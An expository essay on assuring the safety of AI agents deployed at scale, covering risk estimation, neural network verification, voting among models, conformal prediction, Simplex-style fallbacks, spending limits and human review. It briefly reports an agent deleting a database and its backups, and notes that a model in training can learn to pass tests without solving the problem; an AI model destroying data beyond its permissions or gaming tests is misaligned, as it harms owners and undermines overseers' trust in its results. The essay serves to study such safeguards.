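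Even thorough assessments can be badly wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) showed how a small doubt can dominate the result. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger on a new model, knowing nothing else about it, faces a risk of about

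$$0.9 \times 10^{-7} + 0.1 \times 10^{-2} \approx 10^{-3}$$

or 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certifiers were wrong.

Test records also need to include the type of each failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that decides whether a car needs an emergency intervention. It can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. They found that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A refund agent's log should likewise separate needless refusals from payments to the wrong person.

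### Counting near misses

Near misses are more common than accidents, so testers can measure them sooner. Suppose 1 near miss in 100 turns into an accident. To show that accidents happen less than once in a million tasks, a company would need to show that near misses happen less than once in 10,000 tasks. That takes 30,000 tests without a near miss instead of 3 million without an accident.

*CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the safety of machine-learning components, describes near misses as one kind of evidence to combine with tests and records from use. For an agent, a near miss might be an attempt at a forbidden deletion that database permissions blocked.

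Near misses can be used to estimate the rate of accidents only if the ratio between the two is known and stays the same. Measuring the ratio requires some accidents, and an update to the system may change it. Some accidents, such as the deletion of a database, can happen without a near miss beforehand.

### Letting safe use support more use

Bishop and colleagues propose estimating the risk over a limited amount of future use, which is a more modest claim than a failure rate for all time. An assessor could ask, for example, whether a fleet of cars has a 90% chance of getting through the next year without an accident caused by its self-driving software. They use the term "confidence horizon" for the amount of future use that keeps the risk within a chosen limit. Each period without a mishap extends it.

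As a rough guide, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 90% chance of no mishap if the next stage is one-ninth as long as the mishap-free record so far. After 90,000 refunds without a mishap, the next stage would be 10,000 refunds. If each copy of the agent handles 100 refunds a day, ten copies will finish that stage in ten days and 100 copies in one. As the fleet grows, people therefore have less time to learn from each stage.

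Prior evidence lets the company move faster. If an assessor is already 90% sure that the agent has no fault of the relevant kind, the chance of another 90,000 refunds without a mishap is about 97%, even under the most pessimistic assumption about the other 10%. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the chance is 50%.

Early use is especially good at exposing very bad systems. In Strigini's airliner example, an aircraft model with one accident in 100 flights would almost never complete 1,000 flights safely. After 1,000 safe flights, the risk on the next one falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7 million. But the assessor has to know how dangerous the bad models are. If they had one accident in 1,000 flights instead, over a third of them would complete 1,000 flights safely, and the risk on the next flight would still be about 1 in 25,000.

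These calculations assume that the next stage resembles the last, that the system hasn't changed for the worse, and that mishaps are independent and are discovered before the company expands further. The company must also be able to withstand a mishap, since a 90% chance of a clean stage leaves a 10% chance of a bad one. That risk may be acceptable if the loss is one wrong refund, but not if it is a deletion that would put the company out of business.

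## Can the behaviour of a learned system be proved safe?

An agent that passes every test may still fail on an input that nobody tried. A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so it could rule out a ruinous failure that no practical amount of testing could. Researchers can already prove useful facts about small neural networks, but not about the large language models inside today's agents. For many kinds of harm, they also can't state precisely what they would have to prove. It is often easier to prove something about a model's output, such as a piece of code, than about the model itself.

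### What a proof covers

A neural network is a function $f$ that turns one list of numbers into another. To verify it, someone chooses a region $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, then proves that

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

For a network that recognises road signs, $X$ might contain every version of one photograph in which each pixel is slightly lighter or darker, and $Y$ every output that ranks "stop sign" highest. The proof covers all those versions, but not a different photograph of the same sign.

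A network with two hidden units is small enough to verify by hand. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

$$h_1 = \max(0, x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0, -x), \qquad y = 2h_1 + 2h_2 - 1$$

A ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the network is safe if $y$ never exceeds 1.

The simplest method passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each hidden unit must lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between $-1$ and $2 + 2 - 1 = 3$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove safety. The two hidden units can't both equal 1, because one is zero whenever the other is positive. The bound doesn't reflect this because the method gives each unit a separate range.

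The bound gets looser as the network gets deeper. Suppose the output feeds into a second copy of the same network, and that into a third, and so on. If the upper bound on a copy's input is $U$, the bound on its output is $2U + 1$. The bound is 3 after one copy, 7 after two, 15 after three and 2,047 after ten, but the true maximum is still 1.

One remedy is to split the input region. If $x$ is at most 0, then $h_1$ is exactly 0 and $y$ lies between −1 and 1. The same holds if $x$ is at least 0, so two cases prove that one copy is safe. But a second copy needs a split within each case, and ten copies can need $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases. (Here a verifier could prove the range of one copy and reuse it, but real networks seldom repeat themselves so neatly.)

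Another remedy is to bound each unit by a formula in $x$ instead of a number. For $x$ between −1 and 1, $h_1$ is at most $(1+x)/2$ and $h_2$ is at most $(1-x)/2$. Adding these bounds cancels $x$, so $h_1 + h_2$ is at most 1 and $y$ is at most 1. This proves safety without any splitting. In larger networks the terms cancel only partly, so the best tools use such formulas first and split where the bounds are still too loose.

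### From aircraft to a yearly competition

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ (about $10^{90}$) combinations of these two states. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) describes how this growth limited early verification tools. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a tool that split a ReLU into its two cases only when the proof required it. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

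They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype uses 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Five inputs describe the situation in the air, and five outputs score the possible advisories. One property to prove might be that the network never advises a turn towards an aircraft close by on that side.

Verifying one property originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. By 2026 such checks had become routine. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 questions about these networks, with a time limit of under two minutes per question. The tools proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample, an input that breaks it, in the other 47.

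The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on some of the competition's other problems. A question counts as settled if the tool found either a proof or a valid counterexample.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings stay close to the grid's limits | 68 of 69 |
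| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. However, researchers chose these problems partly because their tools could attempt them within a time limit.

A tool can settle a question by finding a case where the network fails. For the sentence filter, it proved 418 properties and found counterexamples to the other 662. Provability can also come at the expense of accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained image classifiers so that tools could verify them. One labelled 83.5% of test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove that the correct label was stable for only 66.0%, even when no colour value could change by more than 2 steps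 on a scale of 255. For the remaining correct answers, either an altered picture fooled the network or the verifier ran out of time. When Kaulen trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of 8 steps, it labelled only 57.2% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

Verifiers are programs too, and can be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, still had 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner had one. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that an input very close to the boundary may therefore break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. The same rounding makes language models give different answers at temperature zero.

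Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. The claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, so the organisers want tools to eventually supply a proof that separate software can verify. Such proofs matter more as AI systems begin to write the tools. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and received no penalties, which is good evidence that it works but not a proof.

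### How far this is from a language model

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. Qwen3-235B, the model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has about 1,700 times as many. The gap is wider for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. The competition's vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and their designers kept them shallow and narrow to make verification feasible.

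Language models also have too many possible inputs to check one by one. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible prompts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that treats the model as a black box would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier that examines the model's internals can do better, but its bounds loosen from layer to layer. If each of 12 layers can at most double a change in its input, the combined bound allows a change to grow 4,096-fold, even if no actual change grows that much. Developers could train a model to be less sensitive to changes in its input, but the paper argues that this would prevent the sharp shifts of attention that some tasks require.

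*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, predicts the same next token when the numbers that represent the input change very slightly. At one size of change, the method certified about 40% of 50 examples. These certificates are not strict proofs, because the method relies on a safety margin that its developers set by experiment. A smaller margin certified 54%, but some of those certificates were wrong.

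Stable next tokens also do not come close to ensuring safe behaviour. The competition's sentence filter illustrates the problem. It is meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns the sentence into numbers, which the small filter classifies. To define the region a proof would cover, researchers generated rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box around their numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that match no real sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

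Even if faster tools removed all these limits, someone would still have to state the property to be proved. Whether "the agent never deletes data that its owner wants to keep" holds depends not only on the model's output but also on what the command does to the database and what the owner wants.

### A model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose a framework for guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. A world model describes how the system's actions change its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

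For a coding agent, the world model could describe how each command changes a database's tables and backups. The specification could be that no live table loses a row without the owner's approval. The verifier would check each plan before the agent carries it out and reject any that could break this rule.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system never breaks the specification in the model. A weaker one is a sound upper limit on the probability that it does, such as one in a million per day. An asymptotic guarantee is weaker still, because it ensures only that the verifier's estimate approaches the right answer with enough data or computing, and the estimate may be far off when someone has to decide. A long list of passed tests that sets no limit on the probability of failure would not qualify as a guarantee.

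Every form holds only relative to the world model. If the verifier shows that the probability of a violation is at most $p$ when the model is right, and the model has a probability $q$ of being wrong in a way that matters, then

$$\text{probability of a violation} \le p + q$$

If $p$ is one in a billion and $q$ is one in 1,000, the total could be almost exactly one in 1,000. Improving the proof would hardly change the total, as in Strigini's example of new airliners.

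*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly anticipates the problem by saying that the model should include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. For instance, a model for a self-driving car could assume that every road is icy, so that a braking guarantee would also hold on dry roads. But the car would then drive slowly even in summer. This caution also helps only with hazards that someone has thought to include.

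### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone can build such models for the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with those rules, he adds, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, and that data is very hard to collect. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that proving a molecule harmless to people would require knowing what it does in the body, and he says that about 40% of human RNA is still unknown. He compares the knowledge required to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

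Proponents reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification requires, and that some useful specifications require little. For example, proving that a laboratory robot never opens a freezer of dangerous samples without two people's approval doesn't require understanding the human body. This is a good answer where people can prevent harm by restricting access. It is weaker when the system's purpose is to produce something new, such as a drug, because then the danger lies in the product.

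Social harms are also difficult because a verifier can't check "treat customers fairly" until somebody defines fairness, and people disagree about the definition. Even a simple limit on risk requires deciding who may accept that risk on whose behalf. Proponents acknowledge these problems, and some are studying ways for the people affected to deliberate over specifications. Deliberation could make a specification more legitimate, but it couldn't ensure that the specification covers every case.

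People can also do things the model doesn't cover. One of Waymo's remote staff gave a car the wrong answer about a school bus. A proof that the car always stops after a correct answer would not have helped. Someone can also remove the verifier, change an agent's permissions or run a different system that has no guarantee. Proponents can add human error to the model, but only as a guess about how often people will err. They also suggest monitors that compare events with the model during operation and raise an alarm when the two differ.

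Another objection is that engineers have known formal methods for decades and seldom use them outside a few specialised fields. Supporters answer that this was largely because proofs took so much work, and that AI may soon make them much easier to produce, just as stronger attackers make them more necessary. Recent events support the claim that proofs are becoming easier to produce, at least in mathematics and software, but easier proofs would not supply the missing facts about biology.

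*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) raises a theoretical objection by proving that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once. It defines a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, as trusted if people assume that it is safe, and as generally intelligent if it always matches or exceeds human ability. This definition of safety allows no errors, so the result doesn't rule out a system that is occasionally wrong, or a proof that a particular program never deletes a table.

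### What became of the British programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a funder set up by the British government. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. The original plan was to build tools for models and proofs, train specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the results in physical settings such as energy grids and supply chains. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to let powerful AI act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its plans.

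ARIA has since changed much of that plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the work on specialised AI systems. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models were acquiring the necessary skills faster than he had expected, and that ARIA would more likely than not have found no team worth funding for that work. The £18 million it had set aside went to the tools instead.

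ARIA later dropped a planned second round of physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It let first-round projects finish, including one that interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme now funds eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, on subjects from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

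Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann still hopes that the tools will eventually serve energy, transport and medicine.

ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, not to a failed attempt at physical guarantees, so they are weak evidence that such guarantees are impossible. But they mean the programme will probably end without a broad test of the original idea. The programme kept the part that critics object to least. Hatfield-Dodds, for example, broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though he doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI systems themselves.

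### Proving the output instead

Software is easier to prove safe because its world model can be much smaller. A program follows exact rules, so a proof can cover everything it will do, given some assumptions about the computer that runs it. It also doesn't matter who or what wrote the program, so an AI system can write both the code and a proof that the code meets a specification. A small, well-tested program called the trusted kernel then checks the proof, as Lean's kernel does for mathematical proofs.

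This arrangement works even when the model writing the proofs is unreliable. If a model finds a valid proof in only one attempt out of 100, its user can run it several hundred times and keep a proof that the kernel accepts, because a correct kernel never accepts an invalid one. Dalrymple also points out that a model in training can learn to pass a particular set of tests without solving the problem, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

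The clearest results so far are in mathematics. In November 2025, Hubert and colleagues published a paper in *Nature* describing AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. It had solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, so the results also depended on those translations. Many of the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 also come with Lean proofs.

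For software, the best evidence predates today's AI. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, used formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann recounts that these components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But the effort needed to write such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the software. ARIA is betting that AI can do most of that work. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a newsletter article presenting ARIA's view, treats it as an open question whether the method can secure critical industrial software quickly enough to matter.

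Even if such a proof is possible, someone has to write the right specification. Suppose a company asks an agent for a refund program and requires a proof that no payment exceeds the price of the order. A program that never pays anybody meets this specification. The company adds that customers who return an item within 30 days must receive the full price. The program could now pay twice for the same return, since neither payment exceeds the price. The company can forbid that too, but only once somebody has thought of it. Ammann therefore expects trust to shift to the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine very carefully.

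The proof must also apply to the software that is actually running. Knight Capital's engineers could have proved their new trading code correct in July 2012 and still lost the money, because the eighth server was running the old code.

Most of what an agent does has no complete specification, so no proof checker can determine whether a reply to an angry customer was tactful, or whether a database table that looks abandoned is one the accountant opens every April. But a company could require a proof that its permission software never passes on a deletion without a person's approval. That proof would hold whatever the language model produced, though the person would still have to decide whether to approve each deletion.

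## Can a reliable service be built from unreliable AI components?

A permission program that blocks unapproved deletions makes a service safer without improving the language model inside it. Engineers have long used this approach to build dependable systems from parts that fail. They run several copies of a part, check its output, limit the damage it can do and ask people to handle the remaining cases. They can use all of these methods with AI, but some are much less effective than a simple calculation suggests.

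### Three versions and a vote

Suppose three components do the same task and the service uses the majority answer. Each fails with probability $p$ = 1 in 1,000, independently of the others. The majority can be wrong only if at least two fail:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \text{ in a million}$$

Suppose a tenth of each component's failures have a cause that affects all three. Voting can't catch these shared failures, which happen once in 10,000 tasks. The service's total failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000, some 34 times the rate with full independence. Using five components instead of three would barely help, because all five would still fail together at the same rate.

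*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before running on a million more. Most were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

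Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the shared faults they examined. Several students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different result because of rounding. Supporters of the voting method criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally concluded only that voting can still help, but perhaps less than the independence formula predicts.

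In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. The most common cause was a mistake about the smallest circle that contains three points. Programs written by agents from different companies, in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

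Voting still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged only about 0.3 failures, based on the programs' individual failure counts. Voting removed the errors of isolated bad programs, including one that failed 10,469 times, but not a set of 419 failures that many programs shared. The average of 131 is roughly what would result if just under a third of the groups failed 419 times and the rest almost never failed. These results come from one specification, so the benefit may be larger or smaller for other software.

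A company also can't establish by testing that its components fail together only extremely rarely. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption that failures are independent at the failure rates aviation requires.

Language models share many errors too, so a panel of models may be little better than its best member. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges of other models' answers, the best panel of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. Voting among repeated answers from one model can even lower accuracy. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports a drop from 70.0% to 56.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems. If a model gets a problem wrong more often than right, the majority will usually be wrong.

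A company might require all three models to approve a deletion, rather than a majority, if wrongly approving one would do far more harm than wrongly refusing one. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) presents a way to choose the threshold based on the harm from each kind of error and how often the models err on the same cases.

### A million steps without an error

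*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that completed more than a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$ = 1,048,575 moves.

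Meyerson and colleagues made each move a separate task for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, then with a required lead of $k$ votes the right answer wins with probability

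$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

If the model were right 99% of the time, on its own it would make its first mistake after about 100 moves on average. With a lead of three, the vote would pick a wrong move about once in a million moves, which gives a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error. A lead of four would raise this to 99%. The model's actual error rate was closer to 1 in 1,000, so a lead of three was enough.

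The software also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these problems often meant the model had become confused. About a tenth of answers longer than 700 tokens were wrong. Discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Errors were still not perfectly independent, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

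The puzzle suited this method unusually well. It was already divided into steps, and the current position contained everything needed for the next move. Each step had one right answer, so the software could count identical votes. Wrong votes changed nothing outside the computer. Meyerson and colleagues also knew every correct move, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample and decide how large a vote lead to require before the full run. They acknowledge that a conventional program can solve the puzzle, but they wanted to study long chains of steps.

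An agent answering an angry customer has few of these advantages. Two good replies will rarely use the same words, so there may be no majority to count. Computer code presents the same problem. In *DIANOIA*, voting improved accuracy on one set of programming problems by only 2 percentage points, since correct programs can look different. Dividing the work into steps can also go wrong. *Multi-Modal Agents for Power Distribution Defect Detection* (2026) describes an agent that planned inspections of electrical equipment and created tasks for equipment that didn't exist, an error in the plan that voting on each task would not have corrected.

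Voting can fail even on a puzzle with clear steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces change places. OpenAI's o4-mini handled most moves almost perfectly, but on a version with only 168 moves, it got a few hard ones wrong more than half the time. On those moves, more votes make the right answer less likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a lead of ten.

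Pushkin and Abbé did better by having the model plan several moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, which sometimes exposed a contradiction. They also found that different models mostly struggled with different moves, so mixing models might help more here than on exam questions, where models often choose the same wrong answer.

Errors that nobody notices are especially harmful in a chain of agents. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far different faults spread from one agent to the next. For wrong results that looked normal, the measure rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as the chain grew from three stages to seven. Tool faults, which were visible, did not spread. It would therefore help if a component could signal that its answer may be wrong.

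### Adding a statistical guarantee to an answer

Conformal prediction provides such a signal by returning a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains how to apply it to almost any model. The user needs a score for each possible answer and perhaps 500 past cases with known answers that the model was not trained on.

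Suppose a model sorts customers' messages into refunds, exchanges and complaints, and a company wants the set to contain the right category at least 80% of the time. To keep the example short, it uses only nine past messages. For each one, it subtracts the probability that the model gave the right category from 1, so a high result means the model was badly wrong. In order, the results are

$$0.05,\ 0.08,\ 0.10,\ 0.15,\ 0.20,\ 0.30,\ 0.40,\ 0.60,\ 0.85$$

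This is the calibration step. For $n$ cases and an allowed error rate $\alpha$, the company takes the result in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Here that is the eighth result, 0.60. For each new message, the set includes every category to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40.

If the model gives "refund" 93%, the set contains only "refund". If it gives "refund" 48%, "exchange" 42% and "complaint" 10%, the set contains both "refund" and "exchange".

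The guarantee comes from how the results rank. If the new message comes from the same source as the other nine, its result is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and whenever it is, the set contains the right category. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although the sets may then be too large to be useful. With 500 past cases and a target of 90%, the sets contain the right category between 90% and 90.2% of the time on average.

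However, the guarantee holds only on average. If 90% of the messages are in English and 10% in Spanish, the sets could contain the right category for 85% of the English messages and only 35% of the Spanish ones, and still reach 80% overall. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the simple version of the method tends to fall short of the guaranteed rate on hard groups of cases. The company could calibrate separately for each language, but it would have to know that language mattered and have enough examples of each.

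The guarantee also requires new cases to resemble the old ones. It may fail after the company launches a new product or fraudsters change their wording, and the company must recalibrate after updating the model. Very strict guarantees require a lot of data. For 99.9% coverage, the company needs at least 999 labelled cases, because with fewer the method can guarantee that coverage only by including every category in its answer.

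### When to refer a case to a person

A company could let the model act whenever the set contains a single category and refer every other message to a person. But the coverage guarantee applies to all messages together, not specifically to those the model acts on. Suppose the guarantee is 90%, and out of 1,000 messages the model acts on 700 and refers 300. About 100 sets will miss the right category, and if all of these are among the 700, one automated decision in seven will be wrong. The company should therefore measure the error rate of the automated decisions directly and set its cut-off accordingly.

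Abstention works only if the model's scores separate its successes from its failures, and in the Princeton tests agents' scores often did this poorly. Disagreement between two programs can be a better warning. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if two separately written programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, the system that controlled the wings' flaps and slats ran two programs and disconnected if their results differed by too much, because the crew could land safely without it. Stopping on disagreement catches any error that only one program makes, but it requires a safe way to stop and misses errors that both programs make.

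Someone must also be available to take the referred cases. Hard cases can arrive together, as they did for Waymo's remote staff during the San Francisco power cut, so a company needs enough staff for its busiest hour.

### A simple system in reserve

Another approach is to pair a component too complex to verify with a simple, verified one. The computer scientist Lui Sha designed the Simplex architecture on this principle. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with a fast, unverified sorting program backed up by a slow, verified one. A small, verified checker lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, remove or change them, then confirms that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if the fast program is faulty.

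For many actions, there is no single right answer that a checker can confirm. In Simplex, the checker therefore tests whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the action. If not, the checker rejects the action and the simple controller takes over. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software was new and complex, while its backup used control rules from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft was supposed to stay within the range of conditions that the backup could handle.

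The simple controller must take over in time. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues explain that the guarantee assumes the system starts in a state from which the simple controller can keep it safe. If an agent has already deleted the only copy of a database, the controller can't restore it. The controller and the switching mechanism also need protection from the AI's faults, so an agent must not be able to edit the program that restricts it.

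*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) presents a version of Simplex that relies on checks while the system runs, so the fallback doesn't need a proof in advance. This is useful when a good fallback is itself too complex to verify.

Unlike voting, this approach depends more on a simple and reliable core than on the degree of diversity, according to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on an earlier paper by Sha. For refunds, the core could be a fixed rule that pays undisputed claims under $50 and sends the rest to a clerk. The AI could handle more cases than the rule, but only within limits that ordinary software can check, such as the price of the order. A simple fallback is much harder to find for writing software or negotiating a contract.

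### Limits, delays and small releases

Some safeguards limit the harm without determining whether the AI is right. For example, during most of the trading day, stock exchanges in the United States pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%. The rule doesn't depend on why prices are falling, so it also covers causes nobody anticipated.

Spending and rate limits work similarly. If an agent can pay at most $50 per refund and 200 refunds an hour, it can't lose more than $10,000 an hour, or $30,000 if staff need three hours to notice a fault. The limit must cover all copies together. If 1,000 copies each have a daily limit of $500 and share a defect, they can lose $500,000 a day. Software must also enforce the limit, which it didn't do for the $2 million limit on the account at Knight Capital.

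Limits also stop legitimate work. If a product recall brings in 1,000 valid refund requests in an hour, 800 customers will have to wait. A company can let a manager raise the limit, but the manager has to decide quickly whether the surge is real.

Making actions reversible gives people more time to catch errors. A database can hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, and a bank can hold a payment overnight. This works only if someone notices the error before the time runs out, and if the agent can't erase the hidden records, as the PocketOS agent erased the backups. Some actions, such as sending a confidential e-mail to the wrong person, can't be undone, so they need a check beforehand.

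A company can also use staged release, giving a new version to a few customers first. This protects well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. Suppose the company handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in five will show up within hours. By the rule of three, the company would need about 3,000 requests, or 30 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 1,000.

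### What a human reviewer can catch

Many companies rely on a person to catch whatever the other safeguards miss. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about control rooms and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine. Experiments had already shown that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep effective attention on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

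Operators also lose skills they no longer use. They then have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, might require the most spending on training.

Approving refunds differs somewhat from watching a dial, because each refund requires a decision. But suppose an agent makes 10,000 refunds a day and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. At 30 seconds each, checking them all takes 83 hours, about a day's work for ten people. Each reviewer would see roughly one error a day among 1,000 refunds. Two reviewers would have less than six seconds for each refund.

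A wrong suggestion from a machine can apparently mislead even experts. In a 2023 experiment in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The researchers made the suggestions wrong on 12 of 40 scans, far more often than a good system would err. People reviewing a good system would rarely see an error, so they may be even less likely to question one.

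A reviewer who has already seen the AI's answer is not an independent check, just as two operators in the same control room are not independent of each other. The company could have the reviewer decide before seeing the answer, but it would then pay for the human work it hoped to avoid.

A company can at least measure how many errors its reviewers catch. It could add 100 wrong refunds to the review queue, use software to block their payment, and count how many the reviewers reject. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Planting only a few errors, and telling reviewers that some are planted but not which ones, might avoid this.

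People can still be a useful safeguard. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an asset, and that few of the usual safety measures would succeed without it. A clerk may notice that a refund request makes no sense even though it breaks no rule, if she has time to look. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She wrote that the process should not be built if engineers can't provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

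## What should be guaranteed before an AI system may act at scale?

Bainbridge advises against building a process whose fast failures would be unacceptable, but this advice is useful only once somebody has decided what is acceptable. Regulators of cars, aircraft and factories have had to decide this. Some compare the machine with an average person, and others with a careful one. Engineers may instead set a maximum failure rate for each degree of harm, or write an argument that the system is safe and have an outsider judge it.

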